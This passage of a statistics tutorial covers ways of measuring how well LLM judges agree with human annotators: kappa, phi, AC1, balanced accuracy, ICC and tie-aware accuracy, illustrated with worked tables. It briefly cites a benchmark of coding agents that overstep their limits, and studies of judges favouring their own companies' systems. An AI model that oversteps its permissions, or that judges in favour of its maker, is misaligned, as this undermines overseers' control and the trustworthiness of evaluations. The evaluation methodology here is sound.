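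Neither kappa nor F1 shows which way a judge errs. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tests models that decide which studies a literature review should include. It reports the number of relevant studies each model loses separately, because two models with similar F1 can differ a lot in this respect. Here are two invented judges screening 500 studies, of which 50 are relevant:

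| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 45 | 5 | 20 | 430 | 95% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Judge B | 36 | 14 | 6 | 444 | 96% | 0.78 | 0.76 |

B loses almost three times as many relevant studies as A. Anyone who sees only the last three columns would call the judges equal.

### Five names for one number

Phi is another common coefficient:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

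For the table with 40 true positives, phi is (1,200 − 200)/√(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) = 0.41. Like kappa, it is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the labels and 1 when they match perfectly.

Statistical software also offers Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Rao and Callison-Burch explain that all four equal phi on yes-or-no data. Pearson's correlation simplifies to the formula above when the data are ones and zeros, and the Matthews coefficient is the same formula under another name. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. The judge's 40 noes share an average rank of 20.5 and its 60 yeses share 70.5, so ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

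Kendall's tau-b looks quite different, because it compares pairs of items. There are 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs made up of a true positive and a true negative, which the judge and the annotators put in the same order. There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs made up of a false positive and a false negative, which they put in opposite orders. The difference is the top line of phi, and the correction for ties produces the bottom line. So a paper that reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall figures of 0.41 for yes-or-no verdicts has one piece of evidence, not three. (If the judge or the annotators give the same answer to every item, all five coefficients are zero divided by zero, and therefore undefined.)

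Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of two, but a different denominator. As a result, kappa is never further from zero than phi, and when there is any association, kappa equals phi only if the judge says yes as often as the annotators do. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat the gap between kappa and phi as a measure of how far the judge's yes rate differs from the annotators'.

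A gap between kappa and phi does indicate that the judge and the annotators have different yes rates, but it is a weak signal. In the example, yes rates of 60% and 50% produce a kappa of 0.400 and a phi of 0.408. Even a judge that answers yes on 90% of items when annotators answer yes on 50% can have a kappa of 0.20 and a phi of 0.33 (TP = 50, FN = 0, FP = 40, TN = 10). The gap also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Printing the two yes rates side by side is simpler.

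### How a rare label lowers kappa

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out that two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate this with similar tables. In one table, two raters both say yes to 40 of 100 items and both say no to 45. In another, they both say yes to 80 and both say no to 5. They agree on 85% of items in each table, but kappa is 0.70 in the first and 0.32 in the second. Because most answers in the second table are yes, two raters answering independently with the same proportions of yes and no would agree on 78% of items by chance, only 7 percentage points below the observed agreement.

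Kappa can also change when the judge does not. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of true yeses and 90% of true noes, and a team tests it on three sets of 1,000 items that differ only in how common yes is:

| Prevalence of yes | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

People often call this the kappa paradox. The low kappa in the last row reflects a real problem, because 98 of the 116 items the judge flags are false alarms, which makes it a poor judge for a team that acts on the flags. But comparing kappas across datasets can mislead. A judge with 0.80 on one task and 0.24 on another may be equally good at both, and a fixed threshold such as "kappa above 0.6" is stricter for rare labels than for common ones.

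Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox is that, at the same rate of agreement, kappa can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they say yes. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, two raters who agree on 60% of items have a kappa of 0.13 when their yes rates are 60% and 70%, and 0.26 when their yes rates are 60% and 30%. Kappa is higher in the second case because raters with such different yes rates would agree less often by chance. A higher kappa therefore does not mean that the yes rates are closer together, even though kappa falls further below phi as they move apart.

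*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compares judges with people on four kinds of violation. The judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on file reading, but −0.01 on environment integrity and −0.02 on resource exhaustion. The paper attributes the negative values to the rarity of these violations, which pushes chance agreement close to 1.

The rarity of violations only partly explains a negative kappa alongside high raw agreement. Kappa is negative only if TP × TN is smaller than FP × FN. With 190 true negatives and 9 mistakes, for example, FP × FN is at most 20, so a single true positive would make kappa positive. A negative kappa with high raw agreement therefore almost always means that the judge and the annotators did not flag any of the same items. There may have been too few violations to test the judge properly, but the result gives a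 team no reason to believe that the judge can find them.

### Gwet's AC1 and the reply to it

Many researchers have responded to the paradox by replacing kappa, most often with AC1, which Gwet (2008) introduced in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 are positive, agree on no negatives, and disagree about the other 7. Their agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is −0.02, which Gwet thinks is plainly wrong.

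The argument is about what "chance" should mean. Kappa's chance term describes two raters who guess on every item. Gwet assumes instead that raters guess only on the items they are unsure of, and that a guess is a fair coin toss. On an item where at least one rater guesses, they agree half the time. Chance agreement is then half the share of such items. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two raters' yes rates. This is 1 when half of the verdicts are yes, and close to 0 when nearly all verdicts are the same. So:

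AC1 = (observed − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

For the 125 people, p is 0.972, the chance term is 0.054 and AC1 is 0.94.

AC1 is now common in studies of judges. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares models with people on whether a document answers a search query, separately for each cluster of similar items. In clusters where nearly all labels were the same, kappa fell towards zero while AC1 still varied, so the researchers made AC1 their main measure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because the paper's validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and the coefficient PABAK, which on yes-or-no data equals twice the accuracy, minus one.

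The main reply is from Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two unrelated raters with the same yes rate p would *disagree*. When one label becomes more common, unrelated raters agree more often, so a given level of agreement should count for less. Kappa falls in that case, but AC1 rises. Their clearest example is two raters who each say yes to 90 of 100 items and never agree on a no. They agree on 80 items, the fewest possible at those yes rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The scale many researchers use to describe kappa in words would label 0.76 "substantial" agreement, and Vach and Gerke argue that it should not be applied to AC1.

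Gwet's own table has the same weakness. One rater classified 2 people as negative, and the other classified 5 different people as negative. If the purpose was to find the negatives, the table gives no evidence that the raters could do it.

Small samples make this worse. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had three legal analysts label the same ten citations from a dataset called BriefMe. All three agreed on 80% of them, AC1 was 0.85, and the multi-rater version of kappa was −0.07. The researchers chose AC1 because kappa is unstable when one label dominates. But these figures require 28 of the 30 labels to be the same. With only two labels of the rarer kind, the sample contains hardly any information on whether the analysts can recognise such citations, whichever coefficient is used.

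For choosing a judge, Vach and Gerke's argument seems stronger. In Rao and Callison-Burch's rare-label table, AC1 is 0.94 for the judge that finds half of the yeses and 0.89 for the program that always answers no. A measure that gives such a program 0.89 is not much help in picking a judge. The paradox also does less harm here than elsewhere, because all the candidates are compared with the same reference labels, so the prevalence is the same for each.

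### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject both kappa and F1 for choosing judges. They recommend the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives the two labels equal weight and does not depend on prevalence. (The judge in the prevalence table above would get 0.90 in every row.) They compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Their paper gives the cell counts, from which the other coefficients follow:

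| | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Phi | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 84.7% | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 89.5% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always "no violation" | 91.7% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The program that never flags anything scores highest of the three on accuracy and AC1. B scores highest on F1 and kappa, phi is nearly a tie, and A scores highest on balanced accuracy.

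Collot and colleagues focus on using a judge to compare how often different systems break a rule. On average, the difference the judge measures between two systems' rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor, known as Youden's J, is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, and it ranks judges exactly as balanced accuracy does. If one system breaks the rule in 5% of replies and another in 15%, the measured gap would be about 6 points with A and about 5 with B.

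A therefore preserves the difference better, but it also flags more items, so its measured rates are noisier. A team can detect a small difference only if the measured gap is large relative to the noise, and near the prevalence of the validation set the ratio of gap to noise is proportional to phi. By that standard the two judges are practically equal. Collot and colleagues included noise in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three random judges and five systems. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the systems best in 75% of scenarios, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They did not test kappa or phi, so the simulation is evidence against accuracy and F1 only.

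A team that acts on individual verdicts must instead decide whether finding 16 more violations is worth 64 more false alarms. The answer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and no coefficient computed from the cells alone can account for that.

### When the judge cannot assess an item

So far every verdict has been a yes or a no. Many judges can also answer "cannot assess", and so can many annotators, though often for different reasons. A judge usually abstains because the text lacks the necessary information, Rao and Callison-Burch note, while a person may do so because the criterion itself is unclear for that item. They give this table of 100 items:

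| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: yes | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Reference label: no | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Reference label: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

There are three common ways to get a figure from it, and each answers a different question:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Accuracy | Kappa | Question |
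|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | Do they agree when both give an answer? |
| Count it as no | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | Do they say yes to the same items? |
| Keep it as a third class | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | Do they also agree on what is unclear? |

The differences in this table are modest, but dropping the items a judge abstains on can easily change which judge scores higher. Suppose judge A answers all 100 items and gets 85 right, while judge B abstains on the 40 hardest and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Dropping B's abstentions from its score puts B ahead, 95% to 85%. But A may have gotten 58 of those same 60 right, which would make it the better judge on the easy items and the only one that attempts the hard ones. Dropping abstentions is fair only if they are unrelated to difficulty, which is rarely plausible. A team that drops them should compare the judges on the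 items both answered and report what share of all items those were.

Counting abstentions as "no" keeps all the items but creates false agreement. Of the 40 items that become true negatives in Rao and Callison-Burch's table, 20 involve at least one "cannot assess". The effect also depends on how the team phrased the criterion. An unreadable reply fails if the question is whether it states the deadline, but passes if the question is whether it contains an insult.

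Keeping "cannot assess" as a third class preserves the most information but makes the choice of coefficient less obvious. Plain kappa treats a yes against a "cannot assess" as just as serious a disagreement as a yes against a no. Treating them differently requires weights, as in the weighted kappa that researchers use for ratings. Phi has no standard version for three classes, and Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are generally no longer equal.

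The right way to score abstentions depends on how they will be handled in use. If a person will review every "cannot assess", the company should measure both the judge's accuracy on the items it answers and the share of items it answers. If the company's software will treat anything other than a yes as a fail, counting abstentions as no matches how the system will behave.

### A real validation table, and six of them pooled

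He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckerBench*, publish the four cells for each of their comparisons, so anyone can redo the calculation. In their benchmark, coding agents write checkers, which are programs that search source code for a particular type of defect. A judge, Claude Opus 5, then decides whether a warning from a checker is a false alarm. Three annotators labelled 100 warnings from checkers for C and C++ without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their majority was the reference label. "Yes" means that the warning is a false alarm:

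| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: yes | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Reference label: no | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

1. Observed agreement is (21 + 74)/100 = 0.95.
2. Chance agreement is 0.23 × 0.24 + 0.77 × 0.76 = 0.640.
3. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.640)/(1 − 0.640) = 0.86.

Precision is 21/24 = 0.88, recall is 21/23 = 0.91 and F1 is 0.89. Phi is 0.86, the same as kappa, because the judge's yes rate is almost the same as the annotators'. Calling every warning genuine would be right 77% of the time. Dividing the standard error of the accuracy by (1 − chance agreement) gives a rough standard error for kappa of 0.022/0.36 = 0.06, so the 95% interval is about 0.74 to 0.98. If the judge had missed two more of the false alarms, kappa would have been 0.80.

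He and colleagues did this for six sets of 100 items. The judge also had to assess how each agent worked and whether its checker captured the defect. Each of the three tasks has one set for C and C++ and one for other languages. The kappas range from 0.76 to 0.86 and average 0.82. The paper's headline figure of 0.85 comes from pooling all 600 verdicts into one table.

The pooled kappa is higher than the average of the six separate kappas because the share of "yes" answers differs between tasks. In the first task, "yes" meant "false alarm", and about a quarter of the warnings were false alarms. In the other tasks, annotators accepted about 70% of the items. The 600 pooled items are therefore 55% yes, which brings chance agreement down to 0.51. The pooled kappa also depends on how the researchers named the answers. If "yes" had meant "genuine warning" in the first task, the six separate kappas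 would be the same, but the pooled kappa would be 0.82.

The effect is small here, but it can be large. Suppose a rubric has one criterion that 80% of replies meet and another that 5% meet. A program that always answers yes to the first and no to the second, without reading the replies, has a kappa of 0 on each criterion. When the two criteria are pooled, its accuracy is 87.5%, its chance agreement is 50%, and its kappa is 0.75, because the pooled kappa gives credit for distinguishing the common criterion from the rare one.

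An average over criteria avoids this problem, but it can hide a criterion on which the judge fails. In SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, the judge's average of 0.30 combines a near-perfect result on file reading with two kappas of about zero. Reese and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations…*, test judges of how chatbots answer users who show signs of psychosis. Overall kappas with the clinical consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three judges, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. For a safety evaluation, the criterion at 0.34 is probably the most important result.

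Agreement on whole items can be lower or higher than agreement on single verdicts. Suppose a reply passes only if it meets all four of the refund company's criteria, and the judge makes one mistake on each of 20 replies out of 100. It is then right on 95% of the 400 verdicts. If every reply deserved to pass, each mistake turns a pass into a fail, so the judge is right on only 80% of replies. If every reply failed two criteria and each mistake was to miss one of those failures, the judge still fails all 100 replies and is right on every one.

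### What to report

The audit by Rao and Callison-Burch covers 24 papers, 21 of them from 2023 or 2024. Eleven mainly concern graded scores, seven concern preferences and only three concern yes-or-no verdicts. The audit lists no paper that reported several of the five equivalent coefficients for raw yes-or-no verdicts, so that mistake may be rarer than their warning suggests. Papers much more often left out information about ties, refusals and abstentions, which readers cannot recover.

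Their checklist has eleven points. For a single judge with yes-or-no verdicts, the most useful are these:

- The four cells, with a statement of what "yes" means. Readers can calculate every coefficient in this section from them.
- Accuracy together with kappa. It also helps to give the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer.
- At most one of phi and its four equivalents.
- The number of abstentions and unusable replies, and what the team did with them.
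- Whether a figure pools the criteria, averages them or scores whole items.
- Any criterion on which the annotators or the judge gave only one answer, with its counts and "not applicable" in place of a coefficient. Leaving it out, or entering a zero, would distort the average.

The cells matter most because they show the direction of the mistakes, which AC1 and kappa do not. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses AC1 as its main coefficient but also reports kappa, prevalence and the full tables. Both of its judges had high agreement with the human majority, but the tables showed that both missed some of the state-aligned framing that people had marked. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of how common this framing is as lower bounds.

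A complete report for the refund company fits in a few lines: "Yes means the reply states the deadline. On 100 randomly drawn replies, the judge had 63 true positives, 7 false negatives, 12 false positives and 18 true negatives, with no abstentions. Accuracy was 81%, compared with 70% for always answering yes. Kappa was 0.53, with a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.72."

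## Measuring agreement on ratings, preferences and rankings

Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a rating on a five-point scale can be wrong by one point or by four, so measures for ordered scores take the size of the error into account. They differ mainly in whether they also penalise a judge for being consistently strict or lenient.

### Two judges, five replies

Suppose the refund company has five replies scored from 1 to 5 for politeness:

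| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 |

Judge A is always exactly one point too low. Judge B gets three replies right, but it scores reply 3 one point too high and reply 5 two points too low. Which judge is better depends on the measure:

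| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Plain kappa | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | 0.43 |
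| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.35 |

**Quadratic-weighted kappa** charges each mistake the square of its size, so a miss of one point costs 1 and a miss of four points costs 16. It then compares the average cost with the cost to expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated:

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (expected mean squared difference)

The expected value is the mean squared difference when every reference score is paired with every score from the judge. For A, the 25 squared differences sum to 77, so their mean is 3.08. The observed mean is 1, so κ_w is 1 − 1/3.08 = 0.68. B's observed mean is also 1, but its expected mean is only 1.64, because B's scores cluster between 2 and 4 and would be close to the reference scores even by chance.

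The expected value also depends on how varied the items are. A judge whose mean squared error is 0.5, and whose scores have the same mean and variance as the annotators', has a κ_w of 0.83 if that variance is 1.5. If nearly all the replies deserve a 4 or a 5 and the variance is 0.4, the same mean squared error gives a κ_w of 0.38. The other coefficients in the table, apart from exact agreement, have a similar weakness, so figures from a varied validation set are not comparable with figures from a uniform one.

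**Krippendorff's alpha** also equals one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all raters' pooled scores. For A, the mean squared difference between any two of the ten pooled scores is 2.87, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.87 = 0.65. Pooling lets alpha handle any number of raters and missing scores. An item with three scores contributes three pairs to the observed disagreement, and an item with one score contributes none. The team also chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. Squared differences assume equal steps between scores, while the ordinal version uses the number of ratings that lie between them.

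Rao and Callison-Burch show that, for yes-or-no labels, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, a common version of kappa for several raters. With 100 items, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, the two differ by about 0.001, so there is no reason to report both. With a third label such as "cannot assess", alpha and Fleiss' kappa can rank judges differently, because alpha can treat that label as lying between yes and no.

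Computing a single alpha over the annotators and the judge together is a mistake, because good agreement among the annotators can hide a judge's poor agreement with them. With three annotators and one judge, only three of the six pairs of ratings on each item involve the judge. Alpha is more useful for measuring agreement among the annotators, with a separate figure for each judge's agreement with the reference scores.

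**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. It has two main versions:

- Consistency = item variance / (item variance + leftover error)
- Absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + variance between raters' averages + leftover error)

For judge A, the item variance is 1.3, the constant gap adds 0.5 and there is no leftover error. Consistency is 1.3/1.3 = 1, and absolute agreement is 1.3/1.8 = 0.72. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, along with an older one-way version. There is no systematic offset if all three are nearly equal, but if consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, there is an offset and the one-way version is misleading.

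Software often also reports an ICC for the average of several raters, which is higher than the ICC for a single rater. If the consistency ICC is 0.5 for a single rater, it is 0.75 for the average of three. A team that will use only one judge should report the single-rater ICC.

### When a constant offset matters

An offset matters whenever someone will use the raw scores. If the company sent back every reply that scored below 3, it would send back one of the five replies using the annotators' scores or judge B's, but three using judge A's. Judge A's average of 2.4 would also understate the quality of an assistant whose replies deserve an average of 3.4.

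The offset doesn't affect a ranking if it is the same for every item. Judge A ranks the replies in exactly the same order as the annotators. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, similarly notes that consistency is enough if researchers want the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but that raters need to agree in absolute terms if researchers want the faces above a fixed score.

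The company could also correct judge A by adding a point to every score. It should estimate the correction on one set of replies and confirm it on another, because real offsets are rarely the same for every reply. For example, a judge can't score a reply a point too low if it deserves a 1, the lowest score.

Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations all ignore a constant offset. Pearson's measures how close the scores lie to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's depend only on the order of the scores. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that both sides put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and its versions differ in how they handle ties. Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding one point far from the rest produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while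 Kendall's tau is 0.82.

### From correlation to kappa in Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* tested what changes when researchers add kappa to correlation. Three expert annotators marked each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing it with a reference answer, and 54 judges did the same task. In the first step, 36 judges reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. The second step averaged each judge's kappa with the individual annotators and turned it into a human-likeness score:

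z = (judge's kappa − mean kappa between annotators) / standard deviation of the kappas between annotators

Twenty-three judges had z between −1 and 1, which counted as human-like. The paper calls four others, with z above 1, "super-consistent" because they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. The other nine, including GPT-4o and GPT-4, failed the second step.

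The paper concludes that correlation alone is not enough. Judge A shows that this is right in principle, but the paper's own results are weak evidence for it. The nine judges that failed the second step had the nine lowest correlations among the 36, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges without kappa. Kappa was more informative among the weak judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B both had a correlation of 0.67, but their kappas were 0.53 and 0.62.

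The human-likeness score is also less precise than it looks. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation rests on three numbers. The human average in the formula also changes with the judge in the group. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same kappa (0.728 and 0.730), but their scores are −1.55 and −2.73. The choice of cut-off matters too: a limit of 0.5 would have left 18 judges and a limit of 1.96 would have left 33. (The paper's table gives the 27 successful judges kappas from 0.753 to 0.813, a wider range than the 0.781 to 0.816 in its text.)

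It is unclear whether being "super-consistent" makes a judge better. The paper suggests that such judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may miss subtleties over which people legitimately disagree. They may also just side with the majority more often than a single annotator does.

### Preferences and ties

With preferences, the first decision is what to do with ties. Suppose annotators and a judge compare reply X with reply Y for 100 questions:

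| | Judge: X better | Judge: Y better | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: X better | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Annotators: Y better | 8 | 26 | 6 | 40 |
| Annotators: tie | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 39 | 16 | 100 |

Counting ties as a third answer gives an agreement of (30 + 26 + 6)/100 = 62%. Keeping only the pairs on which both sides chose a winner gives 56/70 = 80%. Awarding half credit when only one side chose a tie gives 74%. All three figures are correct, but their baselines differ. Random guessing would get about 33% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

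Dropping ties has the same drawback as dropping abstentions, because a judge can raise its score by calling a tie on every difficult pair. The team should therefore report how many pairs are left. Counting a judge's ties as disagreements can be harsh. Han and Kim did this by keeping only votes that chose a winner. Their judges produced ties on 12% to 22% of comparisons, which partly explains the judges' low kappas.

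### Swapping the order of the answers

Many of those ties were pairs for which the verdict changed with the order of the answers. Han and Kim, like Zheng and colleagues, had every pair judged in both orders and recorded a tie when this happened.

Some models change their verdicts much more often than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B. On one set of long answers in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs. Random choice would do that for only half of them, so the judge strongly preferred one position. Newer models do better, but the five judges in Han and Kim's study were still consistent on only 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons.

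The direction of order effects matters as well as their frequency. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons, favouring the second answer in 794 and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts, split much more evenly between first and second answers. If a team always shows its new system's answers second, a judge like Haiku will make the new system look better than it is. Randomising the order removes this advantage on average but leaves noise in each verdict. Running both orders removes more of the noise but doubles the price.

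Repeating a comparison cannot replace swapping the order of the two responses. When Han and Kim ran the two-order procedure three times on about 500 comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result each time for every comparison. But on the full set, its verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders in 14% of comparisons.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge but agreed with the human votes less often than Haiku did. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark of judges that compare audio clips, therefore also reports the share of pairs on which a judge is both consistent and correct. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that judges change their verdicts mostly when the two items in a pair are similar in quality, and that a judge's overall consistency only weakly predicts how well it ranks.

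Order can also affect ratings of a single answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had judges score an answer on several criteria in one prompt and varied the order of the criteria. A criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. A team can avoid the problem by asking about one criterion at a time, or reduce it by rotating the order.

### Tie-aware pairwise accuracy

Scores also imply preferences, because a judge that gives one answer a 4 and another a 3 has ranked them. If both get a 4, they are tied. Deutsch and colleagues studied how to evaluate such implied preferences in machine translation, where automatic metrics score several translations of the same sentence. Ties are common there. In their English–German data, human experts gave equal scores to 53% of pairs, usually because neither translation had an error.

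They propose a simple measure, which is the share of all pairs on which the metric either picks the right order or correctly calls a tie:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

In one example, people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 pairs of translations, the first metric gets only one wrong, because it reverses the order of the last two translations. The second gets nine right but gives different scores to the translations in the six pairs that people scored as equal. Tie-aware accuracy is therefore 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second. Kendall's tau-b is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77), and three other versions of tau that translation researchers have used give the second metric 1.0.

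The choice of agreement statistic had a large effect on the ranking of language models, which tend to use only a few distinct scores. A GPT-4 grader scored 70% of the English–German pairs as ties, while metrics with continuous scores tied about 1%. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked 18 metrics, this grader came first by tau-b, fifteenth by a version of tau that counts every tie as a mistake, and sixth by tie-aware accuracy.

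Tau-b has another flaw that can inflate the scores of bad graders. If a grader gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined for that sentence, and researchers usually leave the sentence out of the average. The metric MaTESe had a higher average tau-b than Metric-X, but its average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X, and Metric-X had the higher average on the same 773 sentences.

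Tie-aware accuracy puts a judge with continuous scores at a disadvantage because such a judge rarely produces exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues solve this with "tie calibration", which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy. The threshold did not always carry over to another year's data, especially when the share of ties had changed. A team that will use the threshold in practice should choose it on the tuning items, like any other setting.

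Tie-aware accuracy also needs a baseline. On the English–German data, the best metric scored 60.5%, but a program that labeled every pair a tie scored 53.4%.

A team also has to choose whether to pair all the answers in the validation set or only answers to the same question. If a judge gives every answer to an easy question a 5 and every answer to a hard one a 2, its scores may correlate well with people's scores overall, even though it can't tell two answers to the same question apart. If the company wants to pick the best of several draft replies, it should compare only drafts for the same customer.

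### Why averaging cancels some errors but not others

When the goal is to rank systems, a judge's mistakes matter only if they change the order. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 60% of questions. Judge C matches people on 70% of questions and makes its mistakes at random, so it picks X on about 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of questions and still ranks X first. Judge D matches people on 85% of questions, but all its mistakes favour Y, so it picks X on only 45% and ranks Y first, even though it is much more accurate than Judge C on individual pairs.

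More questions help judge C but not judge D. C has about a one-in-five chance of putting Y ahead by luck with 100 questions and less than a 1% chance with 1,000, while D becomes almost certain to be wrong as the number of questions grows.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared automated judges' rankings of systems with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Forty-eight judges scored 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions. Eight of the judges were reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single quality score. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted for a verdict in four different ways. Gera and colleagues averaged or otherwise combined each judge's scores to rank the systems, then compared that ranking with the human one.

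The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning it ordered roughly 91% of pairs of systems as humans did. A judge's results on RewardBench, a test of single verdicts, only imperfectly predicted how well it ranked systems. The prompts in the two tests differed slightly, and some reward models may have been tuned to RewardBench. How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Asking for a score in numbers or words generally worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed reference system.

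Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards a system as the average gap between the win rates the judge gives it and its win rates with human voters. Most judges were biased in favour of Athene-70B and often ranked it first. Human voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more across systems produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Because many judges shared the same biases, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

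Some judges exaggerated the differences between systems, so that a system with a human win rate of 80% won more than 90% of the time. These judges tended to rank the systems better (a correlation of 0.55). Exaggeration distorts the scores without changing the order, and larger gaps are easier to detect with few items.

Han and Kim's results with newer judges follow the same pattern. On 22 of 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference with only 25 verdicts per pair. Human votes required samples of 50 or more to do so on eight pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 of the 23 even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts, though running it with reasoning turned off may have contributed. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did. Opus and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies, but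 Haiku was harsher on its own company's systems than voters were. Gera and colleagues also found no consistent tendency for models to favour themselves.

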